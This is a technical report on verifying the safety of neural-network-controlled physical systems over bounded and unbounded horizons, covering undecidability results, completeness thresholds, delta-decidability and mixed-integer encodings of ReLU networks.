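# Bounded and Unbounded Verification of Neural Network Control Loops

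## The control loop and what it means to call it safe

A neural network control loop consists of a physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or a pendulum on a cart, and the neural network that steers it. Control engineers call the physical system the plant. The network takes measurements of the plant and returns a command that changes how the plant moves, and the next measurements go back into the network. Researchers have built neural network controllers for cruise control, drone racing, aircraft collision avoidance and spacecraft docking.

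Designers train such a network with example data or a reward instead of building it from a written specification, and neither the data nor the reward determines what the network should do in every state. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) therefore argue in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that the usual aeronautics practice of checking each software component against its own requirements does not work here, and that the proof has to cover the whole loop. Formal verification aims to provide such a proof, which is a mathematical argument, usually found by a computer, that the loop never enters a state the designers have ruled out, from any allowed starting state. No number of test runs can establish this, because there are infinitely many starting states and each run covers only one.

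Most of these proofs cover a fixed length of time. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 benchmark problems for a yearly competition of verification tools, which cover between 0.4 and 40 seconds. The latest edition again had 12 benchmarks, and four tools took part (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). In the 2025 report's cruise control benchmark, the network runs every 0.1 seconds for 5 seconds, so the proof covers 50 executions of the network, compared with 36,000 in an hour of motorway driving.

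Bounded verification proves that no unsafe state occurs within a fixed time, called the horizon. Unbounded verification proves that no unsafe state ever occurs, however long the loop runs, and is harder to achieve. According to *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), automatic tools that analyse the network and plant together are usually limited to bounded horizons, and their performance degrades rapidly as the horizon grows. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, calls this limit fundamental because approximation errors compound from step to step. That may be true of the two tools it names, NNV and VeriSig 2.0, but it is too strong a claim about the whole approach. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) had already given proofs for unlimited time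 by computing supersets of the reachable states.

### One control period, step by step

The controller usually runs on a digital computer, so it acts at intervals. The time T between two executions is the control period. Within one period, four things happen:

1. At time kT a sampler measures the state x(kT). The state is the list of numbers that, together with the command, determines how the plant moves next; for a car it might hold position, speed and acceleration.
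2. The network turns the sampled state into an output. In many controllers each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every entry. Extra code before and after the network may convert coordinates or pick the highest-scoring manoeuvre.
3. The controller sends out the resulting command u and holds it constant until the next one is due. Control engineers call this a zero-order hold.
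4. The plant follows its differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, u), with u fixed, until time (k+1)T. Then the sampler measures again.

Papers differ on when the command takes effect. In *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) and *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), the command computed from the sample at kT applies from kT onwards, as if the network took no time to run. Clavière and colleagues let the computation take up to a full period and apply its result one period later. An older command is therefore still in force when the plant is sampled, so the plant's state alone does not determine the future. They define the state of the loop as the pair of plant state and current command.

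A shorter control period T usually gives better control, because the network acts on more recent measurements. But halving T also doubles the number of steps to analyse over the same length of time, which makes verification harder. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, point to earlier results in which the region of provably safe states shrank as the controller ran faster. A horizon of N periods lasts NT seconds, so N alone does not specify how much time a safety result covers.

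Between two samples, the network has no influence on the plant, but the plant keeps moving and can enter and leave an unsafe state. In an example from Clavière and colleagues, two aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second, the controller executes once per second, and a collision means coming within 500 feet. When the aircraft approach head-on, the gap closes by 1,300 feet in one period. The collision zone around each aircraft is only 1,000 feet across, so the other can pass through it between consecutive samples, and a check of the sampled instants alone could miss the collision. Clavière and colleagues criticize an earlier analysis of this system, by Julian and Kochenderfer, for considering only discrete instants.

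### The sets and the two claims

A safety claim involves three sets of states. The initial set X₀ contains every state the loop can start in. The unsafe set B contains the states that must not occur. The reachable set R(t) contains every state the loop can be in at time t, starting from any state in X₀ and under any disturbance the model allows, such as wind or sensor noise.

The claim that a cruise controller is safe has a definite meaning only once B has been chosen, and people choose B differently. In the cruise control example of Bacci and colleagues, a state is bad when the two cars have collided. In the competition's version, a state is bad when the gap is below 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed, which is a much stricter safety requirement.

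With these sets, the bounded claim for N control periods is

R(t) ∩ B = ∅ for every t in [0, NT],

and the unbounded claim is

R(t) ∩ B = ∅ for every t ≥ 0.

Here t covers every instant, including those between samples. Some papers use discrete time instead, replacing t with a whole number of steps. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses horizons of 10 to 50 steps and combines the safety claim (avoid the unsafe states) with a claim that every trajectory reaches a goal set within the horizon. Each added step makes the safety claim harder to satisfy, whereas a goal claim that holds for 30 steps also holds for any longer horizon.

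### A loop that is safe for 35 periods

Take a plant whose state is a single number x, and write x′ for the state one period later. Left to itself, x grows by a tenth each period, and the command u adds to it:

x′ = 1.1x + u.

The controller is a network with two neurons,

u = −0.08 ReLU(x) + 0.08 ReLU(−x).

Only the first neuron is active for positive x and only the other for negative x, but u = −0.08x in both cases. The closed loop is therefore x′ = 1.02x. The initial state can be anywhere in [−1, 1], and a state is unsafe when |x| is at least 2.

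After k periods the reachable set is the interval from −1.02^k to 1.02^k. Since 1.02^35 is 1.9999 and 1.02^36 is 2.0399, the loop is safe for 35 periods and unsafe at the 36th. The bounded claim is true for N = 35, and the unbounded claim is false.

If the two weights are changed from 0.08 to 0.2, then u = −0.2x and x′ = 0.9x. The interval now shrinks every period, so the loop stays safe forever. A bounded check with N = 35 gives this loop the same verdict as the loop with weights of 0.08.

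A longer horizon would have told these two apart, but no fixed horizon works for every loop. With weights of 0.0999, the loop is x′ = 1.0001x and first becomes unsafe at period 6,932, whereas with weights of 0.1 it is x′ = x and never becomes unsafe. At ten periods per second, the first loop takes more than eleven minutes to become unsafe, and moving its weights still closer to 0.1 can extend that time without limit.

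A violation within N periods refutes both the bounded and the unbounded claim, while the absence of one proves the bounded claim for N but leaves period N + 1 open. Bacci and colleagues build this asymmetry into their definition, under which a loop is unsafe exactly when some finite run, x₀ to x_k, ends in a bad state. An exact search that keeps lengthening its horizon will therefore eventually expose every unsafe loop. On a safe loop, the same search never finds a violation and never reaches a horizon that would justify stopping.

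Proving that a loop is safe for all time takes an argument that does not depend on the number of periods. For x′ = 0.9x, the argument is short. If |x| is at most 1 now, it is at most 0.9 one period later, so a loop that starts in [−1, 1] stays there. A set that the loop cannot leave once inside is called an invariant. Finding one for a realistic plant and network is most of the work in unbounded verification.

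### Sound, complete, and "unknown"

A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe loop safe, and complete if it proves every safe loop safe. A positive verdict is a proof only if the method is sound. Completeness is also desirable, but no procedure can be both sound and complete for general non-linear plants, a result from decidability theory.

A counterexample is an actual run of the loop that starts in X₀ and ends in B. In the loop x′ = 1.02x, the run from x = 1 is a counterexample at period 36. Simulation can find such runs, and the systematic search for them is called falsification. Falsification can prove that a loop is unsafe but never that it is safe, and it can miss counterexamples that exist. In this example, only starting points within 0.02 of either end of [−1, 1] violate the limit by period 36, so fifty random starts, each run for 36 periods, would find no violation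 more than a third of the time.

Rounding and integration errors can also make a simulation violate the requirement when the exact equations do not. CORA, one of the competition tools, starts with random simulations. If one violates the requirement, CORA therefore repeats that run with a set-based analysis before reporting the loop as falsified.

To prove safety, most tools compute an enclosure, a set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set but may be larger. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one such tool, explains that they do this because computing the exact successor set is in general intractable when a network controls a non-linear plant. If the enclosure does not overlap B, neither does the reachable set, which completes the proof. If it does overlap B, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain a real violation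 or may consist entirely of states that no run visits, called spurious counterexamples.

A method that ignores how u depends on x can quickly produce a false alarm on the safe loop x′ = 0.9x. Suppose it records only that x lies in [−1, 1] and u in [−0.2, 0.2]. Then 1.1x + u lies in [−1.3, 1.3]. The enclosure grows by a factor of 1.3 each period, and after three periods it reaches 2.197 and overlaps the unsafe set. But x′ = 1.3 would require u = +0.2 at x = 1, where the network returns −0.2. The method is sound, but its enclosure is too loose to prove the loop safe.

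Competition tools can therefore return one of three verdicts: verified, falsified or unknown. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give a realistic example of an unknown verdict. On the spacecraft docking benchmark, CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its enclosure grew so large over the 40 seconds that the tool could neither verify nor falsify safety. An inconclusive result does not imply that the loop is unsafe, as Akinwande and colleagues also stress.

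### The proof is about a model

Both safety claims concern equations. Whether the physical plant obeys those equations is a separate question, and no choice of horizon answers it.

Modelling decisions that seem harmless can change the result. The worked example fits a continuous plant, dx/dt = 0.0953x + 0.953u, with a control period of 1. Solving this equation exactly over one period gives x′ = 1.1x + u. A common shortcut replaces the exact solution with a forward Euler step, which adds to x the step length times the rate of change at the start of the period. With u = −0.08x, this yields x′ = 1.0191x, and the first violation moves from period 36 to period 37. A correct proof that the Euler model is safe for 36 periods would therefore not hold for the continuous plant. Applying each command one period late in the exact model, with a command of zero in the first period, moves the first violation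 from period 36 to period 29.

The same thing happens in the single pendulum benchmark, which requires the pendulum's angle to stay between 0 and 1 from half a second to one second after the start. In the 2025 competition, CORA verified this requirement for the continuous plant. Akinwande and colleagues, who follow the organisers' discrete-time guidelines and use Euler steps, report that it does not hold. Both results can be correct because they concern different equations. The tool immrax uses a third model, without the held command, because it supports only continuous feedback. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute disparities on two benchmarks, including the single pendulum, to this difference.

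The proof that u = −0.2x is safe for ever also assumed that the plant multiplies x by 1.1. If the real factor is 1.21, the loop is x′ = 1.01x, and it becomes unsafe at period 70. The usual remedy is to add a bounded disturbance to the model, large enough to cover its difference from the real system. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues describe this as going from a nominal model to one that conforms to the real system. In the example, x′ = 0.9x + w with |w| at most 0.1 still never leaves [−1, 1]. This version covers every plant whose factor lies between 1.0 and 1.2, but not one with a factor of 1.21. Somebody has to justify the size of the disturbance from measurements, and the proof is only as good as that justification. Bacci and colleagues are careful to certify an agent as safe with respect to a model, even though their proofs hold for unlimited time.

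### Three things that can terminate

The word "termination" causes a good deal of confusion in this subject, because three unrelated things can come to an end.

A finite horizon may be enough when the controller's mission has an end. Clavière and colleagues give their loop a target set, and the controller's task is over when the state enters it. In their aircraft example, that happens when the other aircraft leaves sensor range, which they expect within 20 seconds. They set out to prove that the loop is safe until it terminates. Similarly, the loop x′ = 1.02x is acceptable if something guarantees that its task is always over by period 35.

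The verification procedure can also terminate, meaning that the program stops and returns an answer, which this report calls halting. Halting has no fixed relation to the length of the mission. The one-line argument for x′ = 0.9x finishes at once, though the loop it describes runs for ever. A procedure that computes an enclosure period by period up to a fixed N halts after N rounds if each round finishes, though its answer may be "unknown". The procedure of Bacci and colleagues continues until the enclosure contains nothing new, so in the worst case it may never halt.

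Finally, reinforcement learning improves a network by trial and error over many simulated runs, or episodes, which the training software typically cuts off after a set number of steps. Suppose training produces the network with weights of 0.08, and the episodes last 35 periods. From any start in [−1, 1] the network never enters an unsafe state during training, so a penalty for unsafe states never applies and cannot lead the learning algorithm to change the weights. In operation, however, nobody resets the plant after 35 periods, and the next command takes it past 2. Bacci and colleagues give this as one reason to seek unbounded proofs, which show whether the agent has generalised beyond the length of its episodes.

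## What can be decided in principle

Checking one period, then two, then three eventually exposes every unsafe loop, but never halts on a safe one. Whether a loop is safe is undecidable, meaning that no program can take the network's weights and the plant's equations and give the correct answer in finite time for every loop. This is true even for loops much simpler than the ones engineers build. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) proved it for loops that combine a ReLU network with a piecewise-linear plant. In such a plant, the states divide into regions, and within each region a linear formula plus a constant gives the next state.

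### A loop that imitates a computer

The proof starts from the halting problem, which was already known to be undecidable. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has an unlimited tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits on one cell. At each step, the machine uses its current control state and the symbol under the head to look up in a finite table which symbol to write, whether to move the head left or right, and which control state comes next. Some machines eventually enter a final state and stop, while others run forever. The halting problem is to determine which will happen for a given machine and input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every machine and every input.

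Akintunde and colleagues turn any machine and input into a control loop that carries out one machine step per control period. The loop's state is four numbers: the control state q, the symbol s under the head, and two numbers L and R for the tape to the left and right of the head. The tape uses only the symbols 0, 1 and 2, with 0 for a blank cell, so each side of the tape fits into the decimal digits of one number. The first digit of L after the decimal point is the cell directly left of the head, the second is the cell beyond it, and so on. R stores the right side in the same way.

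When the head moves right, the newly written symbol w becomes the nearest cell on the left, and the nearest cell on the right comes under the head. In arithmetic:

L′ = (w + L) / 10

s′ = ⌊10R⌋

R′ = 10R − s′

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ round down to a whole number. Dividing by 10 adds a new digit at the front of L, and multiplying by 10 removes the front digit from R. L and R swap roles for a move to the left.

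Suppose L is 0.12, the head is on a 1, and R is 0.21. From left to right, the tape then reads 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, with the head on the middle cell. According to the table, the machine writes a 2 and moves right. L′ is (2 + 0.12)/10 = 0.212. Ten times R is 2.1, which rounds down to 2, so the head is now on a 2 and R′ is 0.1. The tape now reads 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, with the head on the fourth cell, as the instruction requires.

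Rounding down looks like an obstacle, because a ReLU network always computes a continuous function and rounding down jumps at every whole number. But the digits are only ever 0, 1 or 2, so 10R always lies between 0 and 0.23, between 1 and 1.23, or between 2 and 2.23. Between these ranges there is room for a slope in place of a jump. Four neurons are enough:

⌊x⌋ = 2 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(3x − 4)) − ReLU(1 − ReLU(3x − 1)).

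For x = 2.1, both outer ReLU terms are 0 and the result is 2. For x = 1.2, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so the result is 1. For x = 1.5, the formula gives the wrong result, 1.5, but no tape produces x = 1.5. The table lookup works similarly because q and s are always whole numbers.

Let the unsafe set B contain every state in which q is the machine's final state. The loop is safe for all time exactly when the machine never halts. No program can decide unbounded safety for all such loops, because it would solve the halting problem. Akintunde and colleagues state their theorem for the opposite property, that the loop eventually reaches a given set. Their loop has only one run, so a program that decided either property would also decide the other.

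The difficulty with this loop comes from the unlimited number of periods, together with the unlimited number of digits that a real number can hold. The loop has a single initial state and no disturbance, so it has only one run, which anyone can compute exactly, using fractions, for any finite number of periods. L and R stay in the range from 0 to 0.3, so the difficulty does not come from states that grow without bound.

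The plant does the computing in this construction, while the network returns the same command every period. The network can instead carry out the machine step itself if the plant is x′ = u, which moves to whatever state the controller commands. Either the plant or the network can be linear, but the construction does not work if both are.

### A fixed horizon makes the question decidable

For the same class of loops, the bounded claim, which covers a fixed number of periods k, is decidable. Each neuron is either active or inactive in each period, and fixing that pattern for all k periods makes the whole run a linear function of the initial state. Standard algorithms for linear inequalities can then determine exactly whether some initial state fits the pattern and leads to B. There are finitely many patterns, so an algorithm can check them all.

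The number of patterns is finite but can be large. The two-neuron controller from the worked example has 2^70 patterns over 35 periods, or about 10^21, although most are self-contradictory. Akintunde and colleagues instead use a solver for mixed-integer linear programming, which handles linear inequalities in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The solver can rule out large groups of patterns at once.

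How hard the problem is depends on what one wants to prove. Akintunde and colleagues let the plant respond to a command in several ways, up to some maximum b, and use a bounded temporal logic to describe what should happen. In this logic one can claim that the loop is safe for ten periods on every run. One can also nest claims, for example that whatever happens during the next five periods, some continuation still reaches the goal five periods later. For the full logic they prove an upper and a lower bound:

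- Verification is in coNExpTime, which means that whenever a property fails, there is evidence of the failure that a computer can check in exponential time.
- Verification is PSpace-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input.

These bounds leave a gap, so the exact complexity remains open. The exponential growth comes from the nesting. To show that a property holds for every response of the plant, the solver needs a separate copy of the rest of the problem for each one. With three possible responses in each of ten periods, that makes 3^10, or 59,049, copies.

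Plain bounded safety avoids this, because one bad run refutes it. An initial state, the plant's response in each period and the pattern of active neurons are enough to show that a run is bad, and checking them takes polynomial time. Bounded safety is therefore in coNP, as long as the problem size counts all k periods. It is still hard in the worst case because, as Clavière and colleagues point out, checking even one execution of a ReLU network against a condition on its inputs and outputs is NP-hard. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time on some inputs.

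### Why only one side of the question has a search

For piecewise-linear loops, each round of the search with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on halts with an exact answer. Unsafety is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that a program can confirm that any unsafe loop is unsafe but may run for ever on a safe one. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) introduced this kind of search for digital circuits under the name bounded model checking.

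The undecidability theorem implies that no program can report every safe loop as safe and never report an unsafe loop as safe. If such a program existed, one could run it alongside the search for violations. Every loop is either safe or unsafe, so one of the two would always halt with the correct answer. Together they would decide whether any given loop is safe, which the theorem rules out.

The same reasoning limits every method of proof. For any format of safety proof that a computer can check, such as invariants described by polynomial inequalities, a program could list all the candidates and check each one against the loop. If every safe loop had a proof in that format, the program would eventually find it, and it would be the second program that cannot exist. Every format therefore leaves some safe loops without a proof. A sound tool for unbounded verification must sometimes run for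 ever or answer "unknown", and better engineering can make these cases rarer but cannot remove them.

Kroening, Ouaknine and colleagues (2011) write in *Linear Completeness Thresholds for Bounded Model Checking* that bounded model checking almost entirely replaced an older technique among hardware makers within three or four years. They say this happened because many users care more about finding bugs quickly than about proving that there are none. That preference is sensible for a circuit designer who will test the chip anyway, but it is less reassuring for someone who has to certify an aircraft.

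### Completeness thresholds

For systems with finitely many states, a bounded search can prove safety for all time if it goes far enough. A completeness threshold is a number of steps such that, if no violation occurs within that many steps, none ever occurs.

A system that cycles through eight states visits every state it can reach within seven steps, so a seven-step search that finds no unsafe state proves the system safe for all time. Biere and colleagues show that, in general, it is enough to search as many steps as the system's diameter, which is the length of the longest shortest path between any two states connected by a path. If an unsafe state is reachable, it is reachable within that many steps. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005) add in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking* that it is enough to consider paths from the initial states.

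Computing the diameter is difficult for large systems, so researchers often use the recurrence diameter, which is the length of the longest path that never visits a state twice. A solver can find it by looking for longer and longer paths of distinct states until none exist. Comparing every pair of states on a path of length k takes a formula that grows with the square of k. Kroening and Strichman (2003) worked on making this more efficient in *Efficient Computation of Recurrence Diameters*, and Clarke and colleagues give a formula that grows only as k log k. However, the recurrence diameter can be far larger than necessary. If every state leads directly to every other, the diameter is 1, but the longest path without a repeat visits every state.

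Biere and colleagues proved that, for a circuit that rotates the contents of a set of registers, the recurrence diameter equals the number of registers. Their bounded search, with up to ten registers, was therefore a complete proof. They had no such threshold for a circuit that shares a resource between several users, so they could report only that no counterexample of length 5 or 10 exists, which does not rule out longer ones.

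A loop with real-valued states does not, in general, have a finite diameter. If the loop x′ = 0.9x starts at x = 1, it passes through 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, and never returns to an earlier state. There is no longest path and no longest shortest path, although the loop is obviously safe. If the initial set is the whole interval [−1, 1], one of the bounds is still finite. Every state the loop reaches is already an initial state, so the threshold counted from the initial states is zero. This is the invariant argument in a different form, and it depends on this particular loop never leaving the interval.

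A threshold always exists. Clarke and colleagues note that the smallest one is 0 for a safe system and the length of the shortest counterexample for an unsafe one. For the loop x′ = 1.0001x it is 6,932. But finding the smallest threshold is at least as hard as the verification problem. For piecewise-linear loops, no program can compute any valid threshold from the loop's description, because checking that many periods would then decide safety, which is undecidable for these loops.

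### Does finite precision remove the problem?

One objection is that real controllers run on digital hardware, which has limited precision. Double precision, the usual format for scientific computing, holds about sixteen decimal digits, so the tape in the construction would lose everything beyond roughly the sixteenth cell on each side. A machine with a limited tape has finitely many configurations, so one can decide whether it halts by running it until it stops or repeats a configuration.

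The objection is logically correct but does not help much in practice. Sixteen cells on each side of the head and one under it can hold 3^33 different contents, about 5.6 × 10^15. For a machine with ten control states, a computer that steps through a million configurations per second might need nearly 1,800 years to reach a repeat. Realistic loops have even more states. The plant in the aircraft example of Clavière and colleagues has five state variables, and five 64-bit numbers have 2^320 combinations, or about 10^96. Biere and colleagues already considered the number of states too large to use as a threshold for most practical circuits, which involve tens or hundreds of bits. The diameter might be much smaller, but someone would have to prove that.

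The objection also rounds the plant's state, but only the controller computes with finitely many digits. The plant is a physical system whose state can take any real value. Suppose one models the loop x′ = 1.0001x with every state rounded to three decimals. From x = 1 the next state is 1.0001, which rounds back to 1.000, and every other rounded state between −2 and 2 also stays the same. Checking a single period therefore proves the rounded loop safe forever, but the exact loop becomes unsafe at period 6,932. A sound model would treat the controller's rounding error as a disturbance acting on a real-valued plant, and would therefore have infinitely many states again.

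### Non-linear plants and a margin of error

Clavière and colleagues state that even safety over a fixed horizon is undecidable in general when the plant is non-linear, whatever the controller, and cite earlier work for the proof, so they compute an enclosure instead. Safety is still easy to decide for many individual non-linear plants.

Verification can be undecidable even over a finite stretch of time, partly because the solution of a non-linear differential equation usually has no exact formula. A computer can only approximate it, though to as many digits as one likes. Suppose a state is unsafe when x is at least 2, and some run peaks at exactly 2. Computing the peak to ten digits shows only that it lies within a tiny interval around 2. Computing it to a hundred digits shrinks the interval, but it still contains 2 and numbers just below 2. At any precision, the computer cannot distinguish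 a run that reaches 2 from one that misses it by less than the error.

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, respond by changing the question slightly. They allow a one-sided error of a chosen size δ, and show that the problem then becomes decidable for a very wide range of functions. Applied to safety, their approach starts from a formula φ which states that some run enters the unsafe set within the horizon. The formula is built from conditions such as |x| − 2 ≥ 0. Its δ-weakening replaces each 0 by −δ, so this condition becomes |x| − 2 ≥ −δ. *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) describes a procedure that always halts with one of two answers:

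- φ is false, so no run enters the unsafe set and the loop is safe over the horizon, with no error involved.
- The weakened formula is true, so some run enters the unsafe set or comes within the margin of doing so.

If a run comes within the margin but stays outside the unsafe set, both answers are correct and the procedure may give either.

The loop x′ = 1.02x over 35 periods is such a near miss. Its largest value, 1.02^35, is about 0.00011 below the limit of 2. With the initial state as the only unknown and δ = 0.001, the weakened formula is true, so the procedure may raise an alarm even though the loop is safe over this horizon. With δ = 0.0001, the weakened formula is false, so the procedure must report that the loop is safe.

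It always halts because it is enough to check a finite grid of initial states, spaced so finely that |x₃₅| changes by less than δ/2 between any initial state and the nearest grid point. If some grid point leads to a value of |x₃₅| of at least 2 − δ/2, the weakened formula is true. If none does, |x₃₅| is below 2 for every initial state, and φ is false. For δ = 0.0001, about 40,000 grid points are enough. The argument needs a bounded range for each unknown and a computable limit, called a modulus of continuity, on how fast the functions can change. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) lists functions that have one, including polynomials, sines, exponentials, absolute values and the solutions of differential equations whose right-hand side has a bounded slope. ReLU networks also qualify, since ReLU(z) is (z + |z|)/2. A controller that picks the manoeuvre with the highest score does not, because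 its command jumps, but it can be written into the formula as a list of cases. The margin then allows either manoeuvre when two scores are nearly equal.

According to Gao and colleagues, the complexity is also reasonable in theory. Deciding whether a bounded formula has a solution is no harder than propositional satisfiability, even when the formula contains sines and exponentials.

Whether the changed question is good enough depends on the margin, but there is a strong case that it is for a control engineer. *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* shows that the weakened formula is true exactly when some shift of the numbers in φ by at most δ makes φ true. Nobody knows a plant's constants to six decimals, so a loop that becomes unsafe when one of them changes in the sixth decimal is a poor candidate for certification. If an alarm seems spurious, the engineer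 can repeat the check with a smaller δ. If X₀ and B include their boundaries, X₀ is bounded and the motion depends continuously on the initial state, a safe loop keeps some positive distance from B over a fixed horizon, so a small enough δ will prove it safe. Sufficiently accurate simulation will find any run that enters the interior of B. Both methods fail only for loops that touch the boundary of B without entering its interior.

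Piecewise-linear models involve a similar compromise. Akintunde and colleagues remark that piecewise-linear functions can approximate a wide class of non-linear plants to any desired accuracy. An exact verification result for such a model holds for the original plant only if the model also accounts for the approximation error.

These results do not extend to unlimited time. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) applies the method to systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, but only for a bounded number of steps, because the formula has to be finite. Adding a margin around the unsafe set would not make the unbounded question decidable either. In the loop that imitates a Turing machine, the unsafe states are those in which q has one particular whole-number value. Enlarging that set by half a unit adds no state that the loop can reach,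 so the answer is the same for every machine and the question remains undecidable.

### What this means for one given controller

Undecidability means that no single program can give the right answer for every loop in a class. It does not make any particular loop impossible to verify. For example, the loop x′ = 0.9x belongs to the class covered by the theorem, but it can be verified with a one-line proof. Trained controllers usually have some tendency to bring the plant back towards a desired state, and they contain nothing like a tape with unlimited digits.

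Alessio Lomuscio, who helped prove the theorem, has since worked on unbounded proofs. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, present an algorithm for recurrent networks, which carry memory from one execution to the next. Their method is sound and complete for bounded properties, but they claim only soundness for unbounded ones, since the theorem rules out having both in general. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, report verifying unbounded specifications in environments from Gymnasium and PettingZoo, two widely used collections of test problems for reinforcement learning.

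Verifying even a single loop can be as hard as settling an open mathematical problem. Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A Turing machine can test the even numbers in turn and stop at the first exception. The construction of Akintunde and colleagues turns this machine into a specific piecewise-linear loop that is safe for all time if and only if the conjecture is true. All bounded claims about this loop are decidable, and a computer can check them for as many periods as time allows.

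## Exact checks of a fixed number of control periods

To check a bounded claim exactly, one can write the first k periods of the loop as a single formula and ask a solver whether the formula has a solution. This is the bounded model checking of Biere and colleagues, with real numbers as unknowns in place of a circuit's bits. Write F(x) for the state one period after x, with the network and the plant both included in F. A violation within k periods is a solution of

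x₀ ∈ X₀ ∧ x₁ = F(x₀) ∧ x₂ = F(x₁) ∧ … ∧ x_k = F(x_{k−1}) ∧ (x₀ ∈ B ∨ x₁ ∈ B ∨ … ∨ x_k ∈ B),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The first condition makes the run start in an allowed state. The equations in the middle are k copies of the loop, one for each period, and the bracket at the end requires an unsafe state somewhere along the run. Writing a loop out in this way is called unrolling it.

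A solution is a complete run from X₀ to B, which anyone can replay in a simulator. If there is no solution, the model is safe at every sampled instant up to period k. The solver may run out of time, but a loose enclosure never causes it to return "unknown". The formula covers only the periods up to k, so for the loop x′ = 1.02x it has no solution at k = 35 but has one at k = 36. It also doesn't cover the time between samples, when two fast aircraft can pass through each other's collision zone.

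When the environment can respond in several ways, a condition T(x, x′) replaces the equation x′ = F(x). T holds whenever x′ is a possible successor of x. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, note that an exact T is sometimes too complicated to write down. They then use a T that also allows transitions the system cannot make, which keeps the method sound but can produce spurious counterexamples.

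### A ReLU as four inequalities

A mixed-integer linear solver cannot take a ReLU directly, so each one needs a translation. Let z be the number that enters a neuron and y = ReLU(z) the number that leaves it. Suppose a preliminary calculation has shown that z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The encoding adds an unknown δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0

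y ≥ z

y ≤ uδ

y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z. If δ = 0, the first and third force y = 0. For example, if l = −3, u = 5 and z = 2, then δ = 0 would require y to be at most 0 and at least 2, so δ = 1 and y = 2. If z = −1 instead, δ = 1 would require y to be at most −1 and at least 0, so δ = 0 and y = 0. This is called the big-M method because a sufficiently large constant, traditionally written M, keeps the inequality that does not apply from restricting y.

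To avoid trying every combination of zeros and ones, a solver first lets each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear problem it can solve quickly. If even this easier problem has no solution, there is no violation. Otherwise the solver picks a δ with a fractional value, sets it to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another, and continues with both.

How much splitting this takes depends on the bounds. At z = 0 the correct output is 0, but a fractional δ allows outputs up to 1.875 when l = −3 and u = 5, and up to 0.5 when l = −1 and u = 1. Tight bounds let the solver discard a problem early, but bounds tend to loosen with each further period because the looseness from the period before carries over.

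A network with 128 ReLUs, unrolled over 50 periods, needs up to 6,400 binary unknowns, which have 2^6400 combinations. The real number of unknowns can be much smaller, because a neuron whose input is certainly positive or certainly negative needs no δ. Many of the remaining combinations are also impossible. In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) examined an aircraft collision avoidance network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons, which has about 10^75 on-off patterns if every combination is counted. They took eight slices of the input space, each with all but two inputs fixed, and found between 30,769 and 38,965 linear regions in each. Each slice took between 10 and 13 seconds.

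### Moving the exact set forward

Sotoudeh and Thakur also used these linear regions to check control loops. They start with the polygon of initial states and cut it into pieces on which the network is linear. If the plant is also linear, they can find where each piece moves by moving only its corners. The union of the moved pieces is exactly the set of states one period later. If this set does not touch the unsafe set, they repeat the process for the next period.

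When k grows by one, the exact sets already computed can be reused, and the analysis of the new period starts from the last set. With the unrolled formula, a solver that doesn't reuse its earlier results has to analyse all the earlier periods again.

Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with Reluplex, a solver built for ReLU networks, on three controllers from earlier work. Each loop had two state variables and a linear plant. Both methods had one hour, 16 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory.

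| Controller | Periods checked with exact sets | Periods checked with Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51 (violation found) | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

The pendulum starts with its angle and angular velocity both between −0.35 and 0.35, and it becomes unsafe when either leaves the range from −0.5 to 0.5. The exact sets stayed inside this range for 50 periods and left it on the 51st. Finding this took about 30 minutes of computing. Anyone who checked only 50 periods would have reported that the controller was safe.

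They first removed every initial state that certainly returns to the initial set after one period. This doesn't change whether a violation exists, because a shortest violation never begins in such a state. If it did, the run from its second state on would be a shorter violation.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to other loops. With two state variables, the pieces are flat polygons, whereas an aircraft model with five variables has five-dimensional pieces with far more corners and faces. The original networks also used the smooth function tanh, which neither method can represent exactly. Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced it with a "hard" version that is a straight line between −1 and 1 and constant outside that range. The two functions differ by up to 0.24, so the pendulum violation is established only for the altered network unless someone reproduces it on the original.

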